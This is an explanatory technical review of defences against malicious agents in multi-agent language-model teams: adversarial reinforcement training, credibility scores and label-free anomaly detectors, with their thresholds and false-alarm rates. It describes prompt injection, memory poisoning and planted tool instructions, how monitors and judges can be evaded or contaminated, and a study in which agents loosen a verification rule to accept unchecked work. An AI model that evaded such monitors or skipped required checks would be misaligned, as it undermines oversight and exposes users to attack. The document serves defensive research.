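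None of these judges faced an attacker trying to deceive it. The judge reads the whole conversation to estimate contributions, so a malicious agent could write messages that shift the blame to another agent. A reference answer partly protects the grade, but the judge has no reference for the contributions. The system also shortens long conversations to fit the judge's limit, which may cut the evidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest using several judges, but acknowledge that a judge good enough for the job might be better used to answer the questions itself.

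A new agent starts with a default score, which is 0.5 in the paper and one divided by the number of agents in the researchers' conference slides. After three questions in the example above, agent 1 has a score of 0.446, so it could regain trust by leaving and rejoining under a new name. A lower starting score would make this less attractive, but it would give honest newcomers little influence until they built up a record. The paper offers no solution. MiniRep avoids the problem by assuming that agents keep the same identity from one task to the next, which a company can enforce for its own agents but less easily for agents it hires from outside.

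## Does reinforcement learning remove the need for labelled adversaries?

Reinforcement learning changes the agents themselves, whereas credibility scores change only how much the team relies on each agent. Developers run the team many times, often with an attacker in it, and adjust the agents' weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. If this works, the team needs no separate detector, and nobody has to identify attackers once the team is in use. Developers usually still use labels during training, both in the roles they assign and in the rule that sets the reward.

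### Policies, rewards and group-relative optimisation

Researchers call the model they are training a policy because it assigns each possible response a probability in a given situation. The reward for a response can simply record that the team's final answer was harmful, without identifying an attacker.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to turn rewards into changes in the weights. The policy responds to the same prompt several times, and GRPO compares each response with the rest of the group. As Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSafeEvo*, define it, the advantage of response i is

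A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ,

where r_i is its reward, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a team answers a question four times. A safe answer earns 1 point and an unsafe one loses 1, while a correct answer earns another 0.5 and a wrong one loses 0.5. If two answers are safe and correct, one is safe but wrong, and one is unsafe and wrong, the rewards are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 1.22.

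| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Safe and correct | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Safe but wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe and wrong | −1.5 | −1.63 |

If all four answers had been unsafe and wrong, or all four perfect, every advantage would have been 0 and the policy would have learned nothing. Training therefore needs attacks that succeed some of the time, which is one reason to make the attacks harder as the defenders improve. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

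### Evo-MARL trains a chain of agents

*Evo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, August 2025) uses GRPO to train a chain of three agents that analyse a problem, solve it and check the answer. In each training run, the program picks one agent at random as the attacker. It inserts hostile text into that agent's response and into the response of every agent further down the chain, to imitate an attack that spreads. The other agents are the defenders. They earn +1 if the team's final response is safe and another +0.5 if it is correct, with corresponding penalties if it is unsafe or incorrect.

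The defenders share one set of weights, so a single model learns to resist attacks in all three roles. The program develops the attackers by randomly changing and recombining a pool of attack prompts and keeping the ones that work, rather than by reinforcement learning.

"Safe" here means that the response contains nothing harmful. If the fox-hunter team settled on New Hampshire, its answer would still be safe, and the team would lose only the smaller reward for correctness. The attack success rate (ASR) here counts harmful final responses, while the one used for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard counts agents with wrong answers.

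The table shows percentages for teams built on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Responses counted as harmful if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged them.

| Team | ASR, JailBreakV | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, MultiJail | Accuracy, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 22.6 | 69 | 17 | 43 |
| 1.5B, Evo-MARL | 17.4 | 48 | 13 | 48 |
| 3B, untrained | 51.7 | 76 | 43 | 57 |
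| 3B, Evo-MARL | 46.5 | 68 | 36 | 60 |
| 7B, untrained | 24.0 | 36 | 44 | 65 |

Attack success fell on every benchmark, by 4 to 21 points. The 1.5B team beat the untrained 7B team on JailBreakV and MultiJail even before training. Its win after training is therefore weak support for the Evo-MARL paper's argument that this kind of training can do as much for safety as a larger model. The gains in mathematics were small. On a 100-question test, one team got five more answers right and the other got three more.

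The only baselines are untrained models, so the results don't show how much the evolving attacks contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with a team trained on a fixed set of attacks or one protected by an ordinary guard.

### AdvEvo-MARL trains the attackers as well

*AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) trains attackers and defenders together. The attackers first learn from about 4,000 worked examples of rewriting harmful requests so that a model is more likely to comply. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attackers when the team's final output is harmful and the defenders when it is safe.

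A defender's reward also depends on its own response. Otherwise, an agent that wrote something harmful would be rewarded whenever a colleague corrected it in time. If s is the score for safety, t for the task and f for correct formatting, the rewards are

defender: αs + βt + γf

attacker: γf − αs

The values s and t are each either +1 or −1. In the first half of training, α is 1 and β is 0.5, so safety counts for more, and in the second half the two weights swap.

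AdvEvo-MARL uses REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO, and compares each agent's reward with the average for its own side. The printed formula averages rewards within a single run, which can't be quite right for the attackers. They all share the same verdict on the final output, so subtracting their average would cancel it and leave only differences in formatting. The attackers' prompts did become more varied during training, so the code presumably compares rewards across runs.

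The tests used teams of three agents in a chain, a tree or a complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other. The attacks changed one agent's profile, inserted hostile text into messages or altered the user's instructions. The two defended baselines were Challenger, in which each agent checks its own input before responding, and Inspector, in which one extra agent monitors all the messages. The table shows ASR in per cent for each graph, averaged over the seven combinations of attack and task. The first four columns of results are for Qwen2.5-7B.

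| Graph | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | AdvEvo-MARL | GPT-4o-mini, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 18.5 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Tree | 28.4 | 22.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Complete | 30.8 | 22.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

AdvEvo-MARL had the lowest average of the Qwen teams in all three graphs, but Inspector came within four points of it without any training. The experiments don't test the objection that a team with a guard agent is defenceless once somebody compromises the guard, because none of the three attacks targets it. GPT-4o-mini with no defence did about as well as the trained team, so the method may mainly help small models that are easy to mislead.

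A team can also give a safe final answer after some of its agents have behaved unsafely. The AdvEvo-MARL paper reports a contagion rate, the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in the conversation. When hostile messages interrupted mathematics problems in the complete graph, 3.3% of the trained 7B team's final outputs were harmful, but 45.2% of its agents had behaved unsafely. The paper states in its text that contagion stays below 35%, but its table contradicts this.

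Training did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. The 7B team improved on the mathematics, coding and science benchmarks, even though it trained only on mathematics tasks, and the 3B team lost at most three points. Letting the attackers learn, rather than drawing attacks from a fixed pool, lowered ASR by 12 points when the attack changed an agent's profile, but made little difference for the other two attacks.

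### Who knows which agent is the attacker?

In both methods, the training program assigns the attacker and defender roles and uses them in training, although neither method fits a classifier to labels and the defenders are never told who is attacking. In AdvEvo-MARL, the role sets the sign of the safety reward. Early in training, a harmful final output adds 1 to an attacker's safety reward and subtracts 1 from a defender's. If the program mixed up the two roles, it would push the weights in the wrong direction, much as a wrong label does in G-Safeguard. In Evo-MARL, the role determines which responses the program corrupts and which it trains on.

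A role is therefore effectively an adversary label, since it records which agent is malicious and the training depends on it. Like the simulated labels used to train detectors, it needs no manual labelling but covers only attacks that the program can produce.

People also supplied the starting material for AdvEvo-MARL. Its warm-up began with 1,000 harmful requests from public datasets, which someone had to identify as harmful. A judge then has to decide what counts as safe during training. If it rates a message that passes on a customer's address as safe, the defenders will earn a reward for letting the message through.

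### A label inside the reward

*Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) uses the label directly in the reward. The method, released in July 2026, protects one model in conversation with one partner, who may be an ordinary user or an attacker whose aim becomes clear only after several messages. The model can't see which. At each turn, it writes several guesses about what the partner wants. A critic, a small scoring function trained by reinforcement learning, rates the guesses, and the model bases its reply on one of them, usually one with a high rating.

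A harmless reply earns a reward of 1 point whoever the partner is, and a helpful reply earns another point only if the partner is benign. During training, the simulator takes the partner's status from the dataset, which labels every prompt as adversarial or benign.

When an attacker asks for dangerous instructions, refusing earns 1 point for harmlessness and complying earns 0. If the reward included a point for helpfulness regardless of who was asking, complying could also earn 1 point, and the critic would have no reason to prefer refusing. The label breaks this tie by limiting the helpfulness point to benign users. With a benign user, refusing still earns 1 point but a safe, useful answer earns 2, so the critic doesn't learn to refuse everything.

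After training, the critic works without labels and can guide a model it wasn't trained with. It raised the share of attacks that GPT-5.4-mini resisted from 45.9% to 75.5% in simulated medical conversations and from 48.3% to 71.3% on the general benchmark WildJailbreak. The share of benign requests completed fell from 99.0% to 96.2% in the medical conversations and stayed at about 98% on WildJailbreak. Belaire and colleagues didn't test a team. To use the same reward in a team, a trainer would need to know which of an agent's teammates were hostile.

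### Rewards that ignore who is malicious

Some rewards depend only on how the agents answer. In *The Value of Variance*, Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026) train debating agents to stick to their answers, agree with one another and finish with a clear majority. Their method, UDPO, also gives a reward if the majority is right. The table shows percentage accuracy on GSM8K for teams of five with up to three compromised agents.

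| Compromised agents | Ordinary debate | UDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4 | 92.3 |
| 1 | 54.9 | 79.6 |
| 2 | 41.8 | 68.9 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 56.2 |

The trained team is far more accurate in every row, but much of the gain comes from being better at mathematics. One compromised agent lowers the untrained team's accuracy by 13.5 points and the trained team's by 12.7, which is nearly the same. UDPO clearly helps when three agents are compromised, and on CSQA and TruthfulQA it roughly halves the accuracy lost to a single compromised agent.

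UDPO needs no adversary labels, but it still needs the correct answers to its training questions. If every member of the fox-hunter team argued for the wrong answer, New Hampshire, throughout the debate, the team would receive full rewards for stability and agreement. Only the reward for a correct majority would show that the answer was wrong.

Rewarding correct answers alone doesn't teach models to resist misleading peers either. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to reward models for answering correctly after seeing answers from reliable and unreliable peers. This gave the best overall performance of the methods compared, but left the models less robust to social influence than before training. A model can learn to solve more questions alone and still give up a right answer when its peers disagree.

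Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, add an adversary without using any examples of attacks. In their method, SRPO, an artificial partner learns to lower the agent's reward as much as it can, while a penalty keeps its behaviour close to that of the real partner:

adversary's loss = agent's reward + (1/τ) × distance from the real partner.

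With a large τ, the adversary can deviate further, so the agent has to prepare for worse partners. The penalty keeps the adversary's behaviour plausible, so the agent doesn't become cautious about things no partner would do.

In debates about GSM8K questions with an untrained Llama model, agents trained with SRPO were 1.7 to 8.5 points more accurate than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The Llama model was weak but not hostile, so it is unknown whether SRPO also protects against a partner that lies on purpose.

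### When feedback punishes an agent for refusing

Rewarding a team for good outcomes can even make it easier to attack. In *PROVE* (November 2026), Luo, Fu and colleagues studied pairs of agents that work together for ten episodes. In each episode, both agents solve a task, then accept or reject each other's work. They may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But they can exchange only about 1,000 characters, and most logs are 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, so the rule always requires them to reject.

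The feedback on each verdict depends on whether the work was correct, which it was in 87% of cases, and not on whether the agent followed the rule. If p is the chance that the work is correct and a right verdict earns 10 points, accepting blindly earns 10p on average, or 8.7 points, while following the rule earns 10(1 − p), or 1.3. The agents remember this feedback and adjust to it. One agent rejected its partner's work, learned that the verdict was wrong, wrote itself a note with a looser reading of the rule, and accepted in the next episode. In tests with Qwen3.6-27B, all ten pairs came to routinely accept each other's work without the log.

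Luo and colleagues call this collusion, although neither agent is malicious or means to deceive anyone. It would still help an attacker, since agents that have stopped checking honest work won't check the attacker's either.

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting bad work, but the penalty has to grow as the agents get better. Let a right verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting incorrect work. Accepting blindly still pays if

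λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

At 87% correct, the penalty has to exceed 11 points. At 99% it has to exceed 196.

PROVE rewards the evidence behind a verdict instead.

| Complete log received? | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | +1 |
| Yes | Wrong | −1 |
| No | Reject | 0 |
| No | Accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better than accepting, however reliable the partner is. But rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more. The program compares the messages with the original log to check whether it arrived, so no person or model has to judge that.

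PROVE trains with GRPO, but compares each verdict only with the same verdict in other runs. A correct rejection therefore gets credit even if the rest of the run went badly. The agents also earn a separate reward for solving their own tasks. After four training updates, agents with this reward solved 86.7% of their tasks, compared with 80.8% without it.

The full training used 192 interactions of six episodes each. In new ten-episode interactions, both agents accepted without the log in 1.0% of episodes, down from 65.0% before training. The share of tasks they solved barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. They still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, but they rarely acted on it. In shorter tests with a reworded rule or a different message limit, both agents accepted without the log in less than 2% of episodes. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the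 log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69.0% for its partner.

PROVE's great success is in teaching agents to refuse work they have no way of checking, and its results are much weaker when the messages are long enough to carry the log. The published percentages imply that the complete log failed to arrive for 83 of the trained agents' 200 verdicts in this condition, and that they accepted the work anyway in 66 of those cases. The untrained agents accepted it in 95 of 100 such cases. Luo and colleagues explain that nearly two thirds of the 66 acceptances followed either a complete log in a slightly different format or at least 90% of one. Accepting such logs is reasonable between honest agents, but an attacker could leave out the part that gives it away. The trained agents also accepted incorrect work 15 times in this condition, hardly fewer than the 18 times before training.

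### Labels in training and attacks outside it

None of these methods needs adversary labels at run time. They differ in what the trainer has to know.

| Method | Adversary labels in training | What else the reward needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evo-MARL | Yes, from assigned roles | A safety judge and correct answers |
| AdvEvo-MARL | Yes, from assigned roles | A safety judge and correct answers |
| Robust Critics | Yes, from the dataset | Judges of safety and helpfulness |
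| SRPO | Only for the adversary it creates | Correct answers |
| UDPO | None | Correct answers |
| PROVE | None | Correct answers and the original logs |

The three methods in the lower half of the table train without examples of attacks, but they also have the least evidence of working against attackers. UDPO was tested against only one kind of attack, in which compromised agents slipped plausible errors into their reasoning, and SRPO and PROVE were not tested against any.

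Among methods that train on attacks, AgentSafeEvo (October 2026) gives the best evidence of how well a defence works outside its training data, though it protects a single tool-using agent rather than a team. The attacker invents whole tasks, with false tool descriptions or planted instructions, and gets a higher reward when the defender acts unsafely or fails to do its legitimate work. A language model judges both. Wang and colleagues compared training against this attacker with training against a fixed one, using Qwen3-8B and benchmarks excluded from training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

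| Benchmark | Untrained | Fixed attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 49.1 | 31.0 | 17.8 |
| MCP Security Bench | 60.4 | 38.6 | 31.3 |
| AgentDojo | 22.2 | 6.7 | 6.2 |

The fixed attacker accounts for more than half of the improvement on every benchmark, and for nearly all of it on AgentDojo. The tasks and tools were new to the defender, but most of the kinds of attack were familiar from training, which covered six broad categories. These included instructions hidden in the data that a tool returns, which is also the method AgentDojo uses.

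Training a defender against an attacker can reduce successful attacks without stopping them. On tasks held out from training, 49.8% of the final attacker's attacks on the final defender still succeeded, down from 92.6% against the untrained model. The attacker also became more effective against other models. Its success rate against Llama 3.3 70B rose from 43.7% to 80.7% after it trained against the defender.

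There is less evidence for teams. Evo-MARL's image-based tests put its trained agents behind a model that an attack had already compromised, an arrangement not used in training, and ASR fell by 5 to 21 points. But the attacks in the Evo-MARL and AdvEvo-MARL tests, like those in training, are all meant to make a team produce something harmful. Neither paper tests a team on a clearly different kind of attack from the one it was trained on, whereas Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injection and tested it on false memories. A team that has learned to reject harmful requests might still accept a false document that contains nothing harmful.

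## What must a deployer still supply when no adversary labels are needed?

BlindGuard and similar detectors don't require a deployer to label any attackers, but the deployer must still supply runs it believes to be clean, a rule for how many agents to flag, values for the detector's settings, and some attacks to test the detector on. A deployer usually has to make these choices without knowing the attack, whereas the methods' developers often knew it.

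### Runs believed to be clean

The deployer still has to decide that the training runs contain no attacker. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that training data are rarely free of anomalies in practice, because nobody knows in advance which data are anomalous. Researchers call these undetected anomalies contamination.

BlindGuard and SAIGuard both trained on runs without attacks, so the evidence on contaminated training data comes from other kinds of systems. *ContraLog* (2026) describes a detector for computer log files that trains on normal logs. When up to 2% of the abnormal sequences were mislabelled as normal, the detector did moderately worse. At 5%, its F1 score fell to 62%.

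*IMPACT* (2026) reports that detectors trained on contaminated data learn to pass anomalies that resemble the ones in that data. If an intruder is already active while a company records its clean runs, the detector will learn to treat that intruder's activity in particular as normal. One attack can also contaminate many runs. If an attacker plants one false document and agents retrieve it in every tenth conversation, a tenth of the recordings are contaminated.

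Some detectors tolerate attack data in their training set much better than others. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 detectors for a water treatment plant by adding attack data to their normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. Detectors that judge a case by its distance from nearby examples degraded most. Isolation forest and three other older methods stayed fairly stable, and neural networks fell in between. A detector's accuracy with clean training data didn't predict how well it tolerated the attack data.

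A few attacker messages in the reference data may have little effect on AcMAS because it compares agents with an average. It flags an agent whose score against the average for clean runs is above 0.12. Suppose the honest agents' activations are all alike and an attacker's have a similarity of 0.80 with them, which gives a score of 0.20. If the same attacker supplied 5% of the reference data, its score would fall only to 0.19, still above the threshold. A detector that compared each agent with the most similar training example would match the attacker to its own earlier message and give a score near 0.

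BlindGuard's score should be fairly robust to contamination in supposedly clean training runs, because it relies mostly on ready-made embeddings that those runs don't change. SAIGuard is more vulnerable because it learns to reconstruct whatever its training runs contain.

The safest source of clean runs is a closed copy of the system whose prompts, memory and tools someone has checked. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for agent teams, trained on more than 2,000 simulated harmless runs for each application. But simulated users may make a narrower range of requests than real users, so unusual but legitimate requests could later look like attacks.

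Alternatively, a company can record real conversations and clean the data before training, as *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) recommends. IMPACT estimates how strongly each training example affects the model, then relabels suspicious examples as anomalies. If either approach removes or relabels honest but unusual conversations, the detector will be more likely to flag such conversations in use.

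### When the team changes

Clean runs also go out of date. Suppose a company adds an agent that looks up invoices and returns tables of figures. Its messages are unlike those in the old training runs and those of its teammates, so it may get the highest anomaly score in every conversation without doing anything wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect in their simulated deployment, where normal behaviour shifted over 100 rounds. GUARDIAN, which they trained once and did not update, wrongly flagged 6.4% of honest agents in the first phase and 9.2% in the last. For OpenEvoShield, which keeps updating, the rates were 3.5% and 4.8%.

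After each change to the application, the deployer can record new clean runs and retrain the detector. LumiMAS may need this when an application gains new behaviours, though its training is light enough to repeat on a schedule. If the deployer records runs straight after installing a compromised tool, the detector will learn to treat the attack as normal, so someone should check the tool before recording starts.

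A separate threshold for each role would also help, since an agent that returns tables would be compared only with its own past output. This needs more data, because each role must have enough clean runs.

### How many agents to flag

BlindGuard's main tests flag exactly three agents per team because every attacked team contains three attackers. Miao and colleagues chose a fixed number partly to keep the comparison fair, since some older detectors give every agent a high score and would flag the whole team under a simple threshold.

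Knowing the number of attackers helps considerably. Miao and colleagues also tried flagging only two agents when there were three attackers, in tests whose undefended results match those for prompt injection on MMLU. Averaged over the four graph shapes, the attack success rate (ASR) was 37.6% without a defence, 27.7% with two agents flagged and 21.8% with three. Flagging one agent too few therefore lost more than a third of the reduction in ASR.

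Flagging a fixed number of agents also hides the trade-off between missed attackers and false alarms. If a team has three attackers and the detector flags three agents, every false alarm means one missed attacker, so precision and recall are always equal. In MAADBench, Ma and colleagues similarly use the known number of anomalies in the test set to turn every detector's scores into yes-or-no decisions, even for detectors that train without labels. This doesn't affect the AUCs, but a deployer couldn't reproduce the F1 scores without knowing that number.

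Flagging three of eight agents in a team with no attacker silences three honest ones. Miao and colleagues found that this did almost no harm on CSQA. In one batch of questions, accuracy stayed at 90.0% in three graph shapes and fell to 88.3% in random graphs. The percentages fit a batch of 60 questions, so the drop is a single question. In the other batch, accuracy stayed at 100%.

That result depends on the task. All eight agents answer the same multiple-choice question, so the team can do without three of them. If one agent looks up a customer's account, another calculates a refund and a third writes the reply, silencing either of the first two stops the work.

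Miao and colleagues also tested the alternative, which is to flag every agent whose score exceeds a threshold. The table shows ASRs, in per cent, after three rounds on CSQA.

| Attack and graph | No defence | Threshold | Three agents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, chain | 42.33 | 22.41 | 23.67 |
| Prompt injection, tree | 33.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| Prompt injection, star | 50.33 | 27.00 | 22.00 |
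| Prompt injection, random | 42.00 | 29.31 | 30.00 |
| Memory attack, chain | 26.67 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Memory attack, tree | 21.33 | 6.67 | 7.67 |
| Memory attack, star | 27.00 | 15.67 | 9.33 |
| Memory attack, random | 24.00 | 15.00 | 8.67 |

The threshold works about as well as the fixed number in chains and trees. Under memory attack in star and random graphs, its reduction in ASR is more than a third smaller than the fixed number's. The good results are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report how many agents the threshold flagged, and a threshold that flagged nearly every agent would also stop an attack from spreading.

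A deployer also can't simply copy the paper's threshold score of 0.5. On BlindGuard's scale, three attackers who write identically in a team of eight can't score above 0.25, even if their representations are the exact opposite of everyone else's. Miao and colleagues must have rescaled the scores before applying the threshold, but they don't explain how.

### Setting a threshold from clean runs

A deployer can set a threshold without any examples of attacks by deciding how many false alarms to accept. Suppose the deployer holds 500 clean runs of an eight-agent team out of training. The detector scores each agent in each run, which gives 4,000 scores. If the deployer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile, 200 scores from honest agents fall above it, which is a false alarm rate of 5%. At the 99th percentile, 40 do.

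At the 99.9th percentile, only four scores lie above the threshold, so one or two odd conversations could shift it a lot. A very low false alarm rate therefore requires many more clean runs. If the detector checks agents in every round, the company should use each agent's highest score from the whole run to set the threshold, because an honest agent checked three times has three chances to trigger an alarm.

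The runs must be new to the detector because a network usually rebuilds its own training data better than anything else. A threshold based on training runs will then be too low and cause extra false alarms. Shi and colleagues do set SAIGuard's thresholds on its training runs, though they use a different rule:

threshold = median + k × 1.4826 × MAD.

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of an error from the median error. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve, and k is set to 3.

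This rule is robust to contamination. Suppose nine supposedly clean messages have reconstruction errors of 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 40, and the last is an undetected attack. The median is 4 and the MAD is 1, so the threshold is 8.4 and the detector would flag the same attack next time. With the mean plus three standard deviations, the threshold would be 42.1 and the attack would pass. A percentile is less robust than the median. If hidden attackers account for the top 2% of scores, a threshold at the 99th percentile lets half of them through.

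If errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of them would exceed SAIGuard's threshold. SAIGuard checks nine errors, one for each agent and one for the team, so if they were also independent, it would flag about 1.2% of harmless messages. The real rate is probably higher, because squared errors tend to have more extreme values than a bell curve. To measure it reliably, a deployer has to count alarms on new clean runs.

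### Most alarms will be false

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions with eight agents each, and one session contains three attackers. A detector with that rate flags about 400 of the 7,997 honest agents. If it catches 80% of attackers, it finds 2.4 of the three on average. Only 2.4 of about 402 alarms are then real, a precision of 0.6%.

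If false alarms occur independently, a team of eight honest agents has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one in a session. The company would interrupt about 340 harmless sessions for every session that contains an attack.

Raising the threshold greatly improves precision, but the detector then catches fewer attackers. The table shows the precision for a detector that catches 80% of attackers and for one that catches 40%.

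| False alarm rate per honest agent | False alarms | Precision, 80% caught | Precision, 40% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 80 | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.03% | 2.4 | 50% | 33% |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% is worth losing even half of the detections if the aim is a list of alarms that someone can investigate. That loss matters much more if a missed attack could be catastrophic.

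The 80% figure is optimistic for BlindGuard. If the scores of attackers and honest agents follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of attackers at a 5% false alarm rate requires an AUC of about 96%. With its average AUC of 79%, BlindGuard would catch about 31% at the same false alarm rate. XG-Guard's AUC averaged close to 96% in its developers' tests, but outsiders measured a much lower AUC.

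Other detectors have had false alarm rates above 5%. LumiMAS, which uses reconstruction errors, flagged 26.7% of harmless runs on average across seven kinds of failure. The rate was 6% for instructions planted on a web page and 65% for memory poisoning. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, an earlier detector trained on labelled synthetic traces flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

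LumiMAS's high false-alarm rate may come partly from how its developers chose the threshold. They took the value with the best F1 score on 200 validation runs, half of which contained failures. On such data, a detector that flags every run already has an F1 of 0.67, so this method can select a threshold that causes many false alarms. A company with one attack in 1,000 sessions would need a much stricter threshold.

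### What to do after an alarm

With so many false alarms, the response to an alarm matters as much as the threshold. Asking an honest agent to rewrite its message takes one extra model call, which is usually far less disruptive than cutting its links.

Teams were more accurate with SAIGuard, which leaves the links in place. Under memory attack, they answered 94.3% of questions correctly, compared with 78.4% for XG-Guard, the best of the methods that prune links. But the measure counts a team as correct if at least half of its agents are. This favours SAIGuard, which can also correct the attackers, whereas after pruning, four of the five honest agents have to be right. The 16-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much pruning alone reduces accuracy.

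Having the sender rewrite a message works when someone has altered the message in transit, but a sender with a malicious prompt or altered weights will probably write the same thing again. The deployer then has to replace the prompt or the agent.

A deployer could combine these responses by using two thresholds. In the example above, the 400 false alarms at the 95th percentile could go to a language model for a second check, while the roughly eight agents above the 99.9th percentile could lose their links until a person has reviewed them. The system could also hold back any flagged agent's irreversible actions, such as payments and outgoing emails.

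LumiMAS adds a second check, in which a language model reviews the alarms and can classify a run as harmless. This lowered the false alarm rate by about 60%. In the example, that would still leave 160 false alarms and a precision of 1.5%, even if the model never classified a real attack as harmless. The model also tended to misclassify attacks as hallucinations. An operator who believed that diagnosis might run the task again instead of looking for an intruder.

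### Choosing settings and testing the detector

BlindGuard never trains on a real attack, but its developers compared sizes for its artificial noise by measuring AUC on attacked teams, which requires adversary labels. Shi and colleagues found that SAIGuard's results were stable for values of k from 2 to 4, but they also needed known attacks to measure precision and recall.

The dependence is mild for these two settings because a range of values works about equally well and one value works for every attack, so a deployer could adopt the published values. The threshold is a more serious matter because it depends on the company's own agents and tasks.

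LumiMAS offers a way to choose most settings without labels. It set everything except the threshold to the values that gave the lowest reconstruction error on harmless validation runs. This guards against a badly trained model, but the lowest error may not give the best detection, because a sufficiently flexible model will reconstruct attacks well too.

Clean data can't show how many attackers a detector misses, so the company has to simulate some attacks in a closed copy of the system. It can start from scripts in existing collections such as InjecAgent. ContraLog suggests labelling a small set of anomalies by hand to choose settings such as the threshold. If the company has confirmed some real attacks, it can use them to choose these settings or add them to the training data, since even labels for 5% of the failures helped considerably in MAADBench.

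A detector should be tested on attacks that weren't used to tune it. A company could tune its detector on prompt injection, then test it on memory and tool attacks. Repeating this with each type held out in turn would show how much the detector's performance depends on having seen that type during tuning. Randomly splitting the runs of a single attack between tuning and testing would be a much weaker test, because the same script would appear in both sets. That kind of split would not have revealed G-Safeguard's weakness against unfamiliar attacks.

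Zhang and colleagues held out four categories of attack in this way. OpenEvoShield caught 71.5% of attacks that flood an agent's memory with text but only 52.2% of attacks carried over from a different field of work. For a company that doesn't know which attacks to expect, the lowest rate is a better guide than the average, since an attacker can choose the method that works.

The test must also be large enough. If a detector catches 80 of 100 attackers in separate runs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. Repeating one attack script many times narrows the range only for that script.

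### Running costs and the choice of method

Running a small detector takes little time. BlindGuard adds about two seconds to three rounds of conversation. It compares every pair of agents, so a team of 80 needs 100 times as many comparisons as a team of eight, but each comparison is quick compared with calling a language model. LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds per decision, while the fastest language-model judge took 8.4 seconds. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the largest language model took 6.2 hours to check 1,345 runs, or about 17 seconds per run.

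Reviewing false alarms is likely to take far more time than running BlindGuard. BlindGuard would add about half an hour of computing over 1,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, the 400 false alarms in the example would take someone about 67 hours to review.

The table matches the data a company has to the methods that can use it.

| What the company has | Suitable methods | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
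| No recorded runs | A ready-made monitor such as AlignmentCheck, or BlindGuard's score on untrained embeddings | Many false alarms; the score also needs an honest majority |
| Clean runs of agents that all answer the same question | XG-Guard or BlindGuard | Attackers and the agents they persuade may outnumber the rest |
| Clean runs of agents with different jobs | AcMAS if the company can read the models' activations; otherwise SAIGuard, after testing on its own team | New tasks or tools may require new clean runs |
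| Clean runs and a few confirmed attacks | A label-free detector with a threshold checked on those attacks, or DeepSAD | The confirmed attacks may all be alike |
| Many labelled attacks of the expected kind | G-Safeguard or INFA-Guard, with a label-free detector alongside | The supervised detector may miss new kinds of attack |
| Reliable grades for finished tasks | Credibility scores | Slow to react, and blind to leaks behind correct answers |
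| Agents it can retrain and simulated attacks | AdvEvo-MARL | Little evidence of protection against other kinds of attack |
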